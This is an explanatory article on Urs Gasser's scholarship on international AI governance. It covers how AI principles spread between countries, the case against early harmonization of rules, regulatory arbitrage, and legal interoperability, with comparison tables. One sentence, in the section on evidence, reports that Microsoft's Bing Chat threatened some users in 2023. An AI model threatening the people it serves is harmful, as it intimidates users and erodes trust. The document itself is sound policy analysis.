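# Urs Gasser on international and global AI governance

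## How do AI principles and rules spread between countries, in Gasser's account?

Urs Gasser is a Swiss legal scholar who studies how societies make rules for new technologies. He is a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and dean of its School of Social Sciences and Technology. According to his TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, he was executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research center on law and digital technology, from 2009 to 2021. The profile also lists a seat on the Colombian president's commission of AI experts. TUM names him as an adviser to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, both of which wrote principles that he credits with shaping national law.

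Governments, companies and professional associations have produced several hundred sets of AI ethics principles and hundreds of bills and regulations, and no world authority decides which of them prevail. In his work on international AI governance, Gasser examines why different countries' rules are similar in some respects and not in others, and how far countries could make them work together.

In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, a book chapter whose manuscript dates from March 2024, Gasser defines AI governance as "the sum of all coexisting forms of collective regulation" of AI systems. This deliberately wide definition covers both hard law, meaning binding statutes, regulations and treaties, and soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, such as ethical principles and technical standards. The two often depend on each other. For example, a statute may set a general duty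 and leave a standards body to specify how a company can meet it.

Gasser describes AI rulemaking as polycentric, a term he borrows from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Governance is polycentric when many decision-making centers have overlapping responsibilities and none has final authority. For instance, a company that sells a diagnostic AI system in Europe may have to comply with the EU's AI Act, medical device law and data protection law, each with its own overseers.

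But the centers are not equally powerful. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined the UN, the OECD, the G7 and similar forums up to mid-2025. He found that companies and civil society take part in them, but states still decide the agenda, the text and how to carry it out, even when the result is only soft law. Few states take part continuously in the most important of these efforts. If Natorski is right, international AI principles spread from a fairly small group of governments.

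### The international texts

Four international instruments recur in Gasser's account. The OECD AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and amended in 2024, call for innovative, trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, from November 2021, addresses a much larger membership and pairs its standards with policy advice and help in building expertise. The G7 Hiroshima Process, which seven large democracies began in 2023, produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, classes the OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts as non-binding.

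The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, so it can bind the states that ratify it. The Council, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. Parties must provide for transparency, oversight, risk assessment and legal remedies when AI violates human rights. They can either apply the convention's provisions directly to private companies or take alternative measures that respect international human rights. *Switzerland what to expect in terms of AI regulation*, on the law firm VISCHER's blog, reports criticism that the convention's wording is very general and that it completely excludes national security and defence.

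### How ideas travel, and what stops them

In the magazine essay *Governing AI With Intelligence*, Gasser (2024) calls the OECD and UNESCO texts "normative baselines" for national rules. National lawmakers take vocabulary and aims from these shared starting points, then write their own rules.

The best evidence for this channel concerns the OECD. Gasser credits it with much of the progress towards a common definition of AI, and the EU's AI Act does define an AI system in nearly the OECD's words. The AI principles that the G7 and G20 agreed on in 2019 also followed the OECD's closely, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und internationales Regelwerk* (2022), a report by the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA). The evidence for UNESCO's influence is weaker. Gasser writes that its Recommendation has informed and often shaped national approaches, but he gives no example of a provision that came from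 it, and in 2022 the EDA found it hard to tell how much weight the text would carry.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, doubts that more texts of this kind help at all. He says there are too many principles, declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority, and compares the effect to crying wolf, since each urgent statement that nobody enforces makes the next one less credible. He distinguishes these from soft law that moves step by step towards binding rules. On that view, the OECD's definition was useful because a legislature used it, but principles that never make it into legislation may do slight harm.

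Gasser's second channel is direct contact between the people who write rules, which he calls cross-pollination. Members of the US Congress have talked with one of the rapporteurs who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. The OECD worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a catalog of AI tools and metrics. American and European officials drafted common terminology through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. Think tanks and universities host meetings, and much other contact takes place on informal video calls.

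Industry lobbyists also help spread AI principles and rules. They often promote the same approach in several jurisdictions, so an idea may spread because it has well-funded advocates rather than because it has worked somewhere.

In the chapter's clearest case of borrowing, the EU's AI Act inspired Brazil's AI bill directly, without an international text in between. The bill also sorts systems by risk and creates a supervisory authority. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts two ways of understanding the Act's influence abroad. One is the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the global standard. In the other, which is closer to cross-pollination, the Act is one approach among several, and its interaction with the others is cooperative and open-ended.

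Gasser gives as much attention to the obstacles to this spread. One is existing law. Relatively relaxed privacy rules and legal safe harbors helped AI companies grow in the United States, and any new AI rule there has to fit around them. Another is culture, since countries' values shape their policies, as when Nordic AI policies draw openly on Nordic values. Large companies also push for rules that suit their business, and governments that see AI as a national security matter hesitate to constrain their own developers. For these reasons, he warns against "copying and pasting rules" from one jurisdiction to another.

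Strict rules may also have little effect in practice. Gasser cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who found a wide gap between China's generative AI rules as written and the authorities' willingness to enforce them during a technological race and an economic slowdown.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano view EU regulation less favorably but reach the same conclusion about copying. In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, they argue that the AI Act reflects needs particular to the EU and does not translate to other jurisdictions. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that they thought could mislead the public into believing AI was already under effective control.

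Gasser attributes similarities between countries' rules to baselines and cross-pollination, and differences to local context. This is reasonable as a description, and he presents the chapter as mainly descriptive. But because the account can fit either outcome, it is testable only where he specifies which elements spread between countries and which stay local.

### Convergence and divergence in 2024

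Gasser compared five measures as they stood in early 2024: the EU's AI Act, Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Brazil's AI bill, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI, and China's interim measures on generative AI. He also drew on softer frameworks such as Singapore's. He compared concepts because the texts were too different to compare clause by clause.

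Most of these arrangements tied duties to risk. The EU, Canadian and Brazilian texts all set stricter requirements for systems judged capable of more harm. Regulatory sandboxes had also become popular. They let companies test products under supervision and lighter rules while the regulator learns about the technology. Singapore had recently opened one for evaluating generative AI. Technical standards were important everywhere, including in places that had chosen hard law. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC can gain a legal presumption of compliance.

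The EU and the United States had deeper disagreements over scope and definitions, individual rights, and enforcement. The AI Act covers uses of AI across the public and private sectors, while the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act was more selective. In Gasser's assessment, Biden's order advanced civil rights and privacy but did not give people the same actionable protection as the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. The EU made its member states chiefly responsible for enforcement and added a coordinating board, whereas the United States left much of it to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency without a comprehensive mandate for AI.

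The techniques had spread further than the guarantees behind them. Even on risk, where agreement looked strongest, Gasser noted substantial differences in how the rules would operate. He saw interoperability, the ability of different bodies of rules to work together without becoming identical, as a possible way to live with these differences.

### Counting the legislation

Part of the evidence comes from a study Gasser did with Kerstin Vokinger and David Schneider. They collected legislative initiatives, including amendments to existing laws, that dealt wholly or partly with AI in the United States, the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. According to the EDA, which printed early results in 2022, the study covered national and EU initiatives from 2015 to early 2022, so it does not count American state laws. The study was still a manuscript under review when Gasser published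 a figure from it in 2024.

The researchers coded each initiative by whom it addressed, what area of life it concerned and what function it served. They took three categories of function from Gasser's wider work. Regulatory elements constrain the development or use of AI, knowledge-generating elements narrow the gap in understanding between those who understand a system and those who do not, and supportive elements, such as funding, enable development.

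| What the study coded | Entries (437 in total) |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | US 285, France 47, Germany 42, EU 35, UK 22, Switzerland 6 |
| Addressee | Government 268, industry 127, both 42 |
| Function | Regulation 242, knowledge generation 102, support 93 |
| Area | Economy 122, public infrastructure 100, security 76, fundamental rights 48, public administration 34, research 30, judiciary 12, cross-sectoral 8, intergovernmental cooperation 7 |

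The 437 entries overstate the number of separate initiatives, because an initiative that both regulated and supported AI appears once for each function. The American share, about 65%, should also be read with care, because the study counted proposals as well as enacted laws, and Congress produces a great many proposals. Bertelsmann Foundation's *Which Countries are Regulating AI?* counted 88 federal AI bills proposed in 2022, of which only nine passed into law. Totals also depend heavily on what a study includes. Sloane and Wüllhorst, in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, worked with 129 regulations, some enacted and some not, from Europe, the United States and Canada.

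Some of the results bear on how rules spread. More than 60% of the entries addressed only government, and nearly 45% were meant to support AI or spread knowledge about it, which suggests that AI law does not consist mainly of restrictions on companies. Gasser reports that American proposals leaned more towards enabling AI than European ones did.

Only seven entries, under 2%, had intergovernmental cooperation as their area, which suggests that lawmakers were mostly writing for domestic purposes. Cross-pollination may still have occurred, since a legislator can borrow a foreign idea without mentioning cooperation. The researchers also assigned each initiative to a single area, so a cooperation clause in a security bill would not be counted. Some American bills had a plainly competitive purpose. The EDA mentions proposals to limit Chinese investment in American companies and exports of AI technology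 to China.

### What became of the five measures

In June 2023, after the European Parliament had voted on its version of the AI Act, Gasser (2023) called it the most ambitious framework to date in the *Science* editorial *An EU landmark for AI governance*, and he expected its impact to reach across borders. The Act became law in 2024. Europe has since become more hesitant. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which are the core of the risk-based design and were to apply from August 2026. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* records that the EU also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which Gasser had counted as part of the European approach.

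Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued before a final vote. Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it. China's interim measures took effect in August 2023, and the government has since added to them, such as with a requirement to label AI-generated content from September 2025.

The sharpest break came in the United States. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and issued one aimed at American leadership and fewer regulatory barriers, according to Info Nexus' *How AI Regulation Is Developing Across the U.S., EU, and Asia*. The following month, Vice President JD Vance argued for faster AI development at an international summit in Paris. Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* treats the speech as a sign of the distance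 between the United States and Europe.

Gasser cited all five measures except the Chinese one as evidence of convergence on risk-based rules. Of those four, the Canadian bill never became law and the American order lasted less than fifteen months. His claim of convergence has not held up well as a prediction about binding national rules.

Convergence has lasted better in standards and risk management. In *How Wide is the Atlantic*, Charumbira (2026) summarizes remarks by a speaker named Dunne, describing NIST's voluntary risk-management framework and the AI Act as more alike than opposed, even though Europe went on to legislate for rights and Washington left matters largely to markets and courts. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, a computer-aided comparison of the wording of the Act and recent US executive orders, found a "profound structural and conceptual divergence". The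 two findings are compatible because NIST's framework is a technical document that can outlast a change of president, while executive orders reflect the politics of the administration that issues them. Sandboxes are harder to judge because there is little evidence on how they have fared across these countries since 2024.

American states complicate the picture further. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the 2025 budget law, and whether the president can override state laws by executive order is an open question for the courts, according to WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes*. State lawmakers also keep up the kind of contact Gasser described. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of them traveled to Paris and Brussels on a German Marshall Fund (GMF) study tour, according to GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*.

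A draft federal bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte would turn the states' common template into a single national framework and override other state law. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes that template as one EU regulators would find familiar. If Congress passed a similar bill, American and European rules would move closer again, this time through state legislation. Gasser's chapter mentions state legislation, but the American measure he compares is the president's order.

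## Should countries adopt the same AI rules?

Gasser thinks it is too early for countries to adopt the same AI rules. He and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, professor of internet governance and regulation at Oxford, argue this in *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, an essay that Foreign Policy magazine published in September 2024, and in a paper, *On the Shoulders of Others*. They accept harmonization (making different countries' rules the same or nearly the same) where regulators know what works.

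### The case against early uniformity

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger call harmonization the right strategy when the purpose of regulation, such as preventing discrimination in hiring, and its tools, such as compulsory audits, are sufficiently clear. A common rule then saves money because a company can design a product once for many markets.

They argue that AI does not meet this condition. According to *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a round-up of Foreign Policy's 2024 essays, they see the fragmentation of AI rules as useful because governments have not yet clearly defined what the rules are for. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, a February 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, they draw a parallel with early steam trains. Authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Regulators of AI may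 also be guarding against the wrong thing. AI systems are known to show bias and invent answers, but human advisers have similar faults, and the two authors ask what baseline regulators are comparing AI with.

If countries adopt a common rule now, they risk regulatory lock-in, which would leave them stuck with a rule that has the wrong goal or achieves its goal poorly.

The alternative draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that a company can succeed either by lowering its costs through scale or by inventing something new. A new product may be inefficient to make at first, but customers who want it will pay a high price. Nobody can reliably plan inventions, so governments that want more of them encourage many different attempts, for example by supporting start-ups or opening regulatory sandboxes. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger apply this reasoning to rulemaking, comparing harmonization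 to cutting the cost of a product that already works, and differing national rules to the many attempts to invent one.

The comparison is weaker for failures, because a company with a bad product loses money and may close, while a bad law can stay in force for decades and harm the people who live under it. The argument therefore also depends on regulatory learning, in which regulators use evidence from their own and others' rules to revise what they do. The essay's subheading, which the Berkman Klein Center reproduces, supports experimentation only "as long as regulators can learn from one another".

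The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, described European and Chinese rules as two experiments of this kind. The EU was writing one law for nearly all uses of AI, while China was issuing separate rules for particular types of algorithms and capabilities. A third country could compare the results before choosing its own approach. But it would be hard to tell which results came from the rules themselves, because the EU and China also differ in their markets, courts and how strictly they enforce their rules.

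### The internet and the cost of differing rules

In the Foreign Policy essay, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger ask whether three decades of internet regulation are a cautionary tale. Countries never agreed on common internet rules, so companies operating across borders have had to deal with different laws on privacy, speech and copyright. Advocates of uniform AI rules can read that history as a warning.

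The two authors concede that diversity raises transaction costs, but they call a warning that others give on behalf of the world's consumers "a bit self-serving" and analytically flawed. The passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the essay does not identify who gives the warning. Large technology companies are the most likely source, because they sell in many countries and would save a great deal under common rules. Judging by *On the Shoulders of Others*, the warning is flawed because it includes the savings from uniform rules but leaves out the harm if every country adopts the same wrong ones.

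Some large companies want common rules. In October 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for shared global safety rules and an emergency brake that could stop an AI system, according to B.T.'s *Microsoft-chef opfordrer til mere AI-regulering* (2026). Smith may be right about safety even though Microsoft would probably benefit from consistent rules.

In a report on trade and regulatory differences in general, the OECD lists the costs of finding out what each country requires, adapting products to those requirements, and showing that they comply. It found that the size of these costs is largely unknown and probably varies a good deal between sectors. Neither side can therefore say how much money a common AI rule would save.

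### A worked example

A small example shows how much the argument depends on learning. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from Gasser or Mayer-Schönberger.

Suppose there are two possible rules, equally likely to be the better one. The better rule gives each country a benefit of 10 per period, and the other gives 4. If all countries use the same rule, each saves another 2 per period. If they use different rules, half start with each. A rule chosen without knowing which is better yields 7 on average, or 9 if every country uses it. Once every country has the better rule, each gets 12.

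| Arrangement | First period | Second period | Average total per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, never revised | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Differing rules, then all adopt the better one | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Differing rules, no learning | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| One rule, corrected if wrong after the first period | 9 | 12 | 21 |

Countries that start with different rules and then learn do better than they would under a permanent uniform rule, but only by 1, because they lose 2 in the first period and gain 3 in the second. The best arrangement in the table is a uniform rule that countries can correct, and the worst is different rules without learning.

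Learning also has to be reliable. If countries with differing rules converge on the better one after the first period with probability *q*, diversity yields 14 + 5*q* on average, which is more than 18 only if *q* is above 0.8. If countries correct a wrong uniform rule in time with probability *p*, uniformity yields 18 + 3*p*, so when *p* is above one third, uniformity is better even if learning is certain.

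A longer time horizon favors diverse rules, because countries bear the losses from experimenting once and benefit from the better rule in every later period. Over ten periods, if countries never revise uniform rules, *q* needs to be only about 0.44 for diverse rules to do as well as uniform ones.

So the argument needs the premise that uniform rules are hard to correct or that regulators learn too little from them. Correction looks easy in the example because a country that gets 4 knows it has the worse rule. Real regulators do not know the possible scores in advance, and a mediocre result might be the best that any rule can achieve. If another country tries a different rule, they can compare the results, which is probably the best reason to accept the premise.

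### Revising rules

The Regulatory Review essay is mainly about correction. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger respond to an apparent choice between acting now, perhaps with ineffective rules, and waiting, which would lose governments the chance to shape the technology. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* also applies to AI. A technology is easy to control early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, but difficult to control by the time they are clear.

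The two authors reject the choice between regulating early and waiting because it assumes that governments get only one attempt. They say waiting is itself a decision, since it affects how society develops, and they compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. Acting early is less dangerous if governments can change the rules later. The authors therefore see revision as a strength of regulation. They want regulators to keep learning from when they draft a rule to when they revise it, and to examine and improve how they learn.

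They attribute this emphasis on humility and learning to "our recent book" but don't name it. It is most likely *Guardrails* (2025), which they wrote together and Princeton University Press issued in paperback in August 2025. Gasser has another book from that year, which Bahr cites in an article on regulatory learning, but he wrote that one with Palfrey.

In the same essay, they admit that regulatory consensus is often hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision. This supports their fear of lock-in, but it also applies to national rules. A parliament that has spent years negotiating its own AI law may be reluctant to replace it with a neighbor's. They could reply that a parliament can amend its law on its own, whereas a common international rule needs the agreement of many governments. That seems right, and it makes international rules harder to correct, but correcting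 national ones can still be difficult.

The EU's AI Act, a uniform rule for 27 countries, provides some evidence on whether shared rules can be corrected. The Commission moved to revise the Act before it fully applied, which shows that correction is possible. However, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger note that commentators saw American pressure behind the move, so it is not a good example of learning from evidence. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* reports that EU acts contain review clauses, monitoring duties and powers to adjust details, but lack the capacity to adapt to what reviews and monitoring find.

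Researchers are working on that gap. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, identify technical sandboxes as the foundation for learning under the Act. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explores how the EU could adapt its open data policies for the same purpose. If this work succeeds, it will help whether countries adopt the same rule or different ones, because it raises the chance of correction (*p* in the worked example).

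Countries could in principle agree on the goals of AI regulation and still experiment with many ways of meeting them. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the goals and rely on market forces and industry research to develop the technical methods. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger could answer that this works only once the goals are clear, and they think the goals are unclear.

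Differing systems may also arrive at similar protections. In *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, Stan (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the United States is reaching the same AI protections as Europe through courts and state law. Virkkunen has an interest in presenting European rules as inevitable. Even if she is right, the similarity alone would not show that American courts and legislatures had learned from Europe's experience.

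### Regulatory arbitrage

When countries' rules differ, companies have a reason to move. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this regulatory arbitrage as a three-step game. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still supplying customers in the stricter one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules to activity abroad.

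Moving is relatively cheap for digital products because companies can copy them at little cost and supply them over the internet. Google, for instance, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use defense protected it. Europeans could use the service, but Google avoided EU copyright liability for the scanning because it had not scanned the books in Europe.

Arbitrage would weaken the strict country's protection. It would also spoil the experiment, because regulators could no longer tell from that country's results what its rule does when companies follow it. Lancieri and colleagues add that companies can share their gains with lenient countries. As technology companies brought well-paid jobs to Ireland, it had more reason to lower taxes and loosen regulation further, at the expense of other EU members. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.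 When a country writes a rule to attract companies, regulators elsewhere can learn little from it about protecting people.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger could reply that governments can respond to evasion without harmonizing their rules. Lancieri and colleagues describe evasion as relatively rare, partly because companies know how governments can respond. American and European competition authorities can prosecute a cartel formed abroad if it raises prices at home. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed a law in 2018 requiring American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

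If many countries adopt this remedy and extend their laws abroad, a company may face conflicting duties that it cannot escape by moving, which adds to the transaction costs that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger concede. A ProMarket summary of the framework suggests that varied local rules can work well when compliance is fairly cheap and economies of scale matter little. Software that one country's employers use for hiring might meet those conditions, but a large general-purpose model sold worldwide does not.

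Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU and the United States will fully harmonize their rules, or that either will impose its own on the world. They predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because countries have too much at stake to let foreign governments dominate AI rules. Some governments also want little common regulation. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti welcomed international AI governance provided it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Gasser wrote in 2024 that no universal strategy was likely to emerge. Critics of regulatory diversity may therefore be comparing it with a universal strategy that is not available.

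### Costs that favor large companies

Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) that fragmented AI rules can strengthen companies that are already dominant. A multinational can employ lawyers and compliance specialists for dozens of regimes, but a start-up often cannot. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University made a similar argument in Foreign Policy in January 2024. The people who oversee the Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based monitoring project, wrote in ProMarket that it had recorded more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in a single year. They saw the problem as the lack of coordination between countries rather than the pace of these developments.

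Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger reply that the warning about costs is self-serving, but that does not address this version of the objection. If differing rules hurt small companies most, a large company may even gain from them, and a start-up that complains is describing a real disadvantage.

They could reply better by separating the cost of differences between rules from the cost of the rules themselves. Chakravorti also objects to requiring red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, because start-ups lack the expertise. A uniform rule that required red-teaming would impose that cost in every market. Marwala wants countries to recognize one another's core safety standards, which would reduce duplicate work while leaving different national laws in place.

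### Harms that cross borders or cannot be undone

A country's experiment with AI rules is fair when that country bears the consequences, but some AI risks spread to other countries. In *The AI power paradox*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman called for at least three overlapping international regimes, including one to prevent an all-out AI arms race. Nonzero's *AI enlightenment is dawning* quotes their claim that there is "little use in regulating AI in some countries" while others leave it unregulated.

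The result of the worked example can change if harm spreads between countries. Suppose that if any country uses the worse rule, every country suffers a single irreversible loss of *D*. With differing rules, at least one country is certain to use the worse rule, so the average total falls from 19 to 19 − *D*. A permanent uniform rule has an even chance of being the better one, so its average falls only from 18 to 18 − *D*/2. Uniformity is therefore preferable if *D* exceeds 2. Countries cannot prevent the loss by learning from one another, because it has already occurred by the time anyone compares results.

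Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger accept harmonization when ends and means are clear, and they could argue that this condition is only half met for AI-enabled catastrophes. Most governments would agree on the goal of preventing one, but they disagree much more about the means. A wrong common rule could also do great damage, for instance by giving every country the same ineffective safeguard.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers domestic regulation of AI applications broadly feasible and already under way, but argues that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of the development of ever more capable systems at the global frontier. This distinction affects the case for different national rules, which is strong for many applications, such as software that ranks job applicants, because a country can observe the effects and mostly bears them itself. The case is much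 weaker for frontier development, where one country's mistake may harm the rest.

Some governments already treat the most capable AI systems separately. In September 2026, 22 heads of state or government called for tighter international oversight of these systems, though critics warned that the plan might be a sham solution (Reich, 2026, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*).

### How much evidence to demand

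A government that regards its rules as experiments may be tempted to delay strict rules until it has the results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before, because there is little evidence of them. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the 1986 disaster. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more research to delay regulation.

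In their Regulatory Review essay, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger reject waiting until the problems are clear and want governments to act provisionally and adjust. But they do not set a standard for how much evidence should trigger a new rule or a revision, so two governments could both claim to follow their advice while one acts and the other keeps studying. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock also argue that society must start building the institutional capacity to govern transformative AI before such systems exist, because building it will take years.

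Another difficulty, according to Casper and colleagues, is that companies control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. If companies can withhold such information, regulators in different countries have little to learn from one another. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate AI risks, and they set out 15 policy goals for doing so.

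Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger could adopt this proposal without giving up their case for diversity. Countries could have different rules on what AI systems may do while requiring companies to disclose similar information about tests and incidents. Regulators could then learn from comparable results. A common disclosure rule would also carry less risk of lock-in than a common rule on the design or use of AI, because it would help reveal its own defects.

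## How could different national rules work together?

Gasser uses the term "legal interoperability" for the ability of different legal systems to work together. A common disclosure rule alongside different national laws would be one form of it. Gasser developed the idea for the internet before applying it to AI. He did much of the internet work with John Palfrey, another law professor, in a joint project of Harvard's Berkman Center and the University of St. Gallen.

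### From railways to law

In *Interop* (2012), Palfrey and Gasser use the American railways to explain interoperability. Companies whose trains crossed the continent needed the same track gauge and a few other common specifications, but each could still choose its own carriages, staff and freight policies. Palfrey and Gasser find the same pattern in four layers of any complex system. Machines have to connect, the receiving machine must be able to use the data, people have to understand one another and want to cooperate, and institutions such as legal systems have to be compatible. For example, two companies in different countries can do business under different contract laws if those laws have enough in common to protect both sides.

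Interoperability comes in degrees, and more is not always better. It can increase competition and choice, but it can also weaken privacy and security, reduce diversity and lock in old technology. Palfrey and Gasser conclude that a good strategy has to find the right degree, but they offer no formula. They warn that outcomes become hard to predict in the most complex systems, such as international financial markets.

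The book's tenth chapter deals with law. A year earlier, Gasser and Palfrey (2011) had introduced legal interoperability in *Fostering innovation and trade in the global information society*. Their example of what happens without it was a 2000 case in which a French court ordered Yahoo to block French users from an auction of Nazi memorabilia that was lawful in the United States, where the company was based.

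Even a shared text may not make national laws fully compatible. Countries implemented the same international copyright treaties differently, and their courts then interpreted them differently, so Gasser and Palfrey rate the result as only "medium" interoperability.

They wanted lawmakers to aim for more legal interoperability by default because it lowers the cost of doing business across borders, encourages growth and can strengthen rights. The claim about cost is the best supported, since registering one EU trademark costs less than registering several national ones. They call the evidence on growth anecdotal. Their example, the surge of foreign investment in China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, could have many causes besides China's changes to its laws.

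They also named regulatory lock-in as a drawback, citing fears that a common EU takeover law would stop member states from competing to write better ones. In *Law as a Network Standard*, Burk (2005) had given a similar warning about the internet. He found the case for international harmonization compelling in many cases, but thought badly applied central control could destroy the benefits it was supposed to protect.

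Gasser is more cautious in *Interoperability in the digital ecosystem* (2015), a discussion paper he wrote alone for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. He advises governments to seek an optimal level of legal interoperability rather than the maximum, and rejects the goal of a uniform "world law". He argues that differences between their laws let countries compete productively and learn from one another. ITU repeated the point in a 2016 report on telecommunications reform. The later case against early uniformity therefore has roots in Gasser's work on interoperability.

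### Five instruments

In 2014, Swiss law professor Rolf H. Weber expanded on the book's legal chapter in *Legal Interoperability as a Tool for Combatting Fragmentation*, a paper published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. In his 2024 chapter on AI, Gasser credits Weber with a list of five instruments.

| Instrument | What countries do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonization | Make their rules the same or nearly the same | An EU directive sets a result that every member state must achieve through its own law |
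| Mutual recognition | Accept what the other country has approved under its own rules | Switzerland and the EU recognize each other's qualifications in listed professions |
| Reciprocity | Grant a benefit only if the other country grants it too | One country exchanges another's driving licenses without a new test if the other does the same |
| Cooperation | Work together while each applies its own law | Two privacy regulators investigating the same data leak share evidence |
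| Standardization | Agree on a common technical specification | Ports around the world handle shipping containers of the same sizes |

Harmonization is on the list even though Gasser presents interoperability as an alternative to full harmonization. The two are compatible if countries harmonize only part of their law. The EU's Copyright Directive, for instance, made the scope and duration of copyright similar across member states but left the exceptions different.

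The EU also shows how much work it takes to keep laws compatible. *Interoperability Case Study* (Tréguer, 2012), written for the Berkman Center's project, treats the whole EU as a set of institutions designed to make different legal systems work together. The European Commission checks how member states carry out directives and can take action against those that deviate, while national courts can ask the European Court of Justice what a provision means. No court does this for the EU and the United States, or for either of them and China, so AI rules that they align on paper may diverge again.

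### Modules for AI

Gasser proposes aligning parts of different AI regimes. Many countries' rules now call for risk assessments, human rights assessments and codes of practice, but somebody still has to work out in detail what each involves. In his magazine essay, Gasser describes such tools as modules that countries and other organizations could cooperate on. Two countries could use the same method of risk assessment even if one bans a system that the other permits.

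Gasser sees two ways to align national rules. One is top-down, through intergovernmental texts such as the OECD's principles and the G7's Hiroshima Process. The Hiroshima Process explicitly allows countries to carry out its guiding principles in their own ways. A 2024 UN resolution calls for "internationally interoperable" ways to identify, classify, test and reduce the risks of AI systems. Trade agreements can also help align rules. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand used their Digital Economy Partnership Agreement to promote ethical AI frameworks.

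The other route is bottom-up, through bodies that include companies, researchers and civil society. The Partnership on AI has written good practices for synthetic media, and the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance has produced building blocks for the safe development and use of generative AI. ETH Zurich and the Swiss government run a network whose members disclose safety problems in generative AI, replicate them and look for fixes.

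In practice the two routes overlap. Gasser puts the Global Partnership on AI on the route from below because its experts come from many sectors, but governments founded it, and in 2024 it partnered with the OECD. A technical group can write a good assessment method, but it gives companies little legal certainty until a regulator accepts the results.

### One system in two jurisdictions

Suppose a company makes software that banks use to estimate whether loan applicants will repay, and it wants to sell the software in the EU and South Korea. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lists loan screening among the uses that can make a system "high-impact". The company therefore has to document the software's risks under both laws.

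| Subject | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Can one document serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process covering health, safety and fundamental rights | A risk management plan | Largely |
| Data and testing | Detailed technical documentation | An overview of the training data where feasible, and records of safety measures | Yes, if it meets the EU's level of detail |
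| Human oversight | A design that lets people monitor the system and intervene | Human management and supervision | Largely |
| Effects on rights | The bank must assess them before first use and notify an authority | Businesses must make an effort to assess them | Only the evidence |
| Entry to the market | Conformity assessment, CE marking and registration | No equivalent; the ministry can confirm on request whether a system is high-impact | No |

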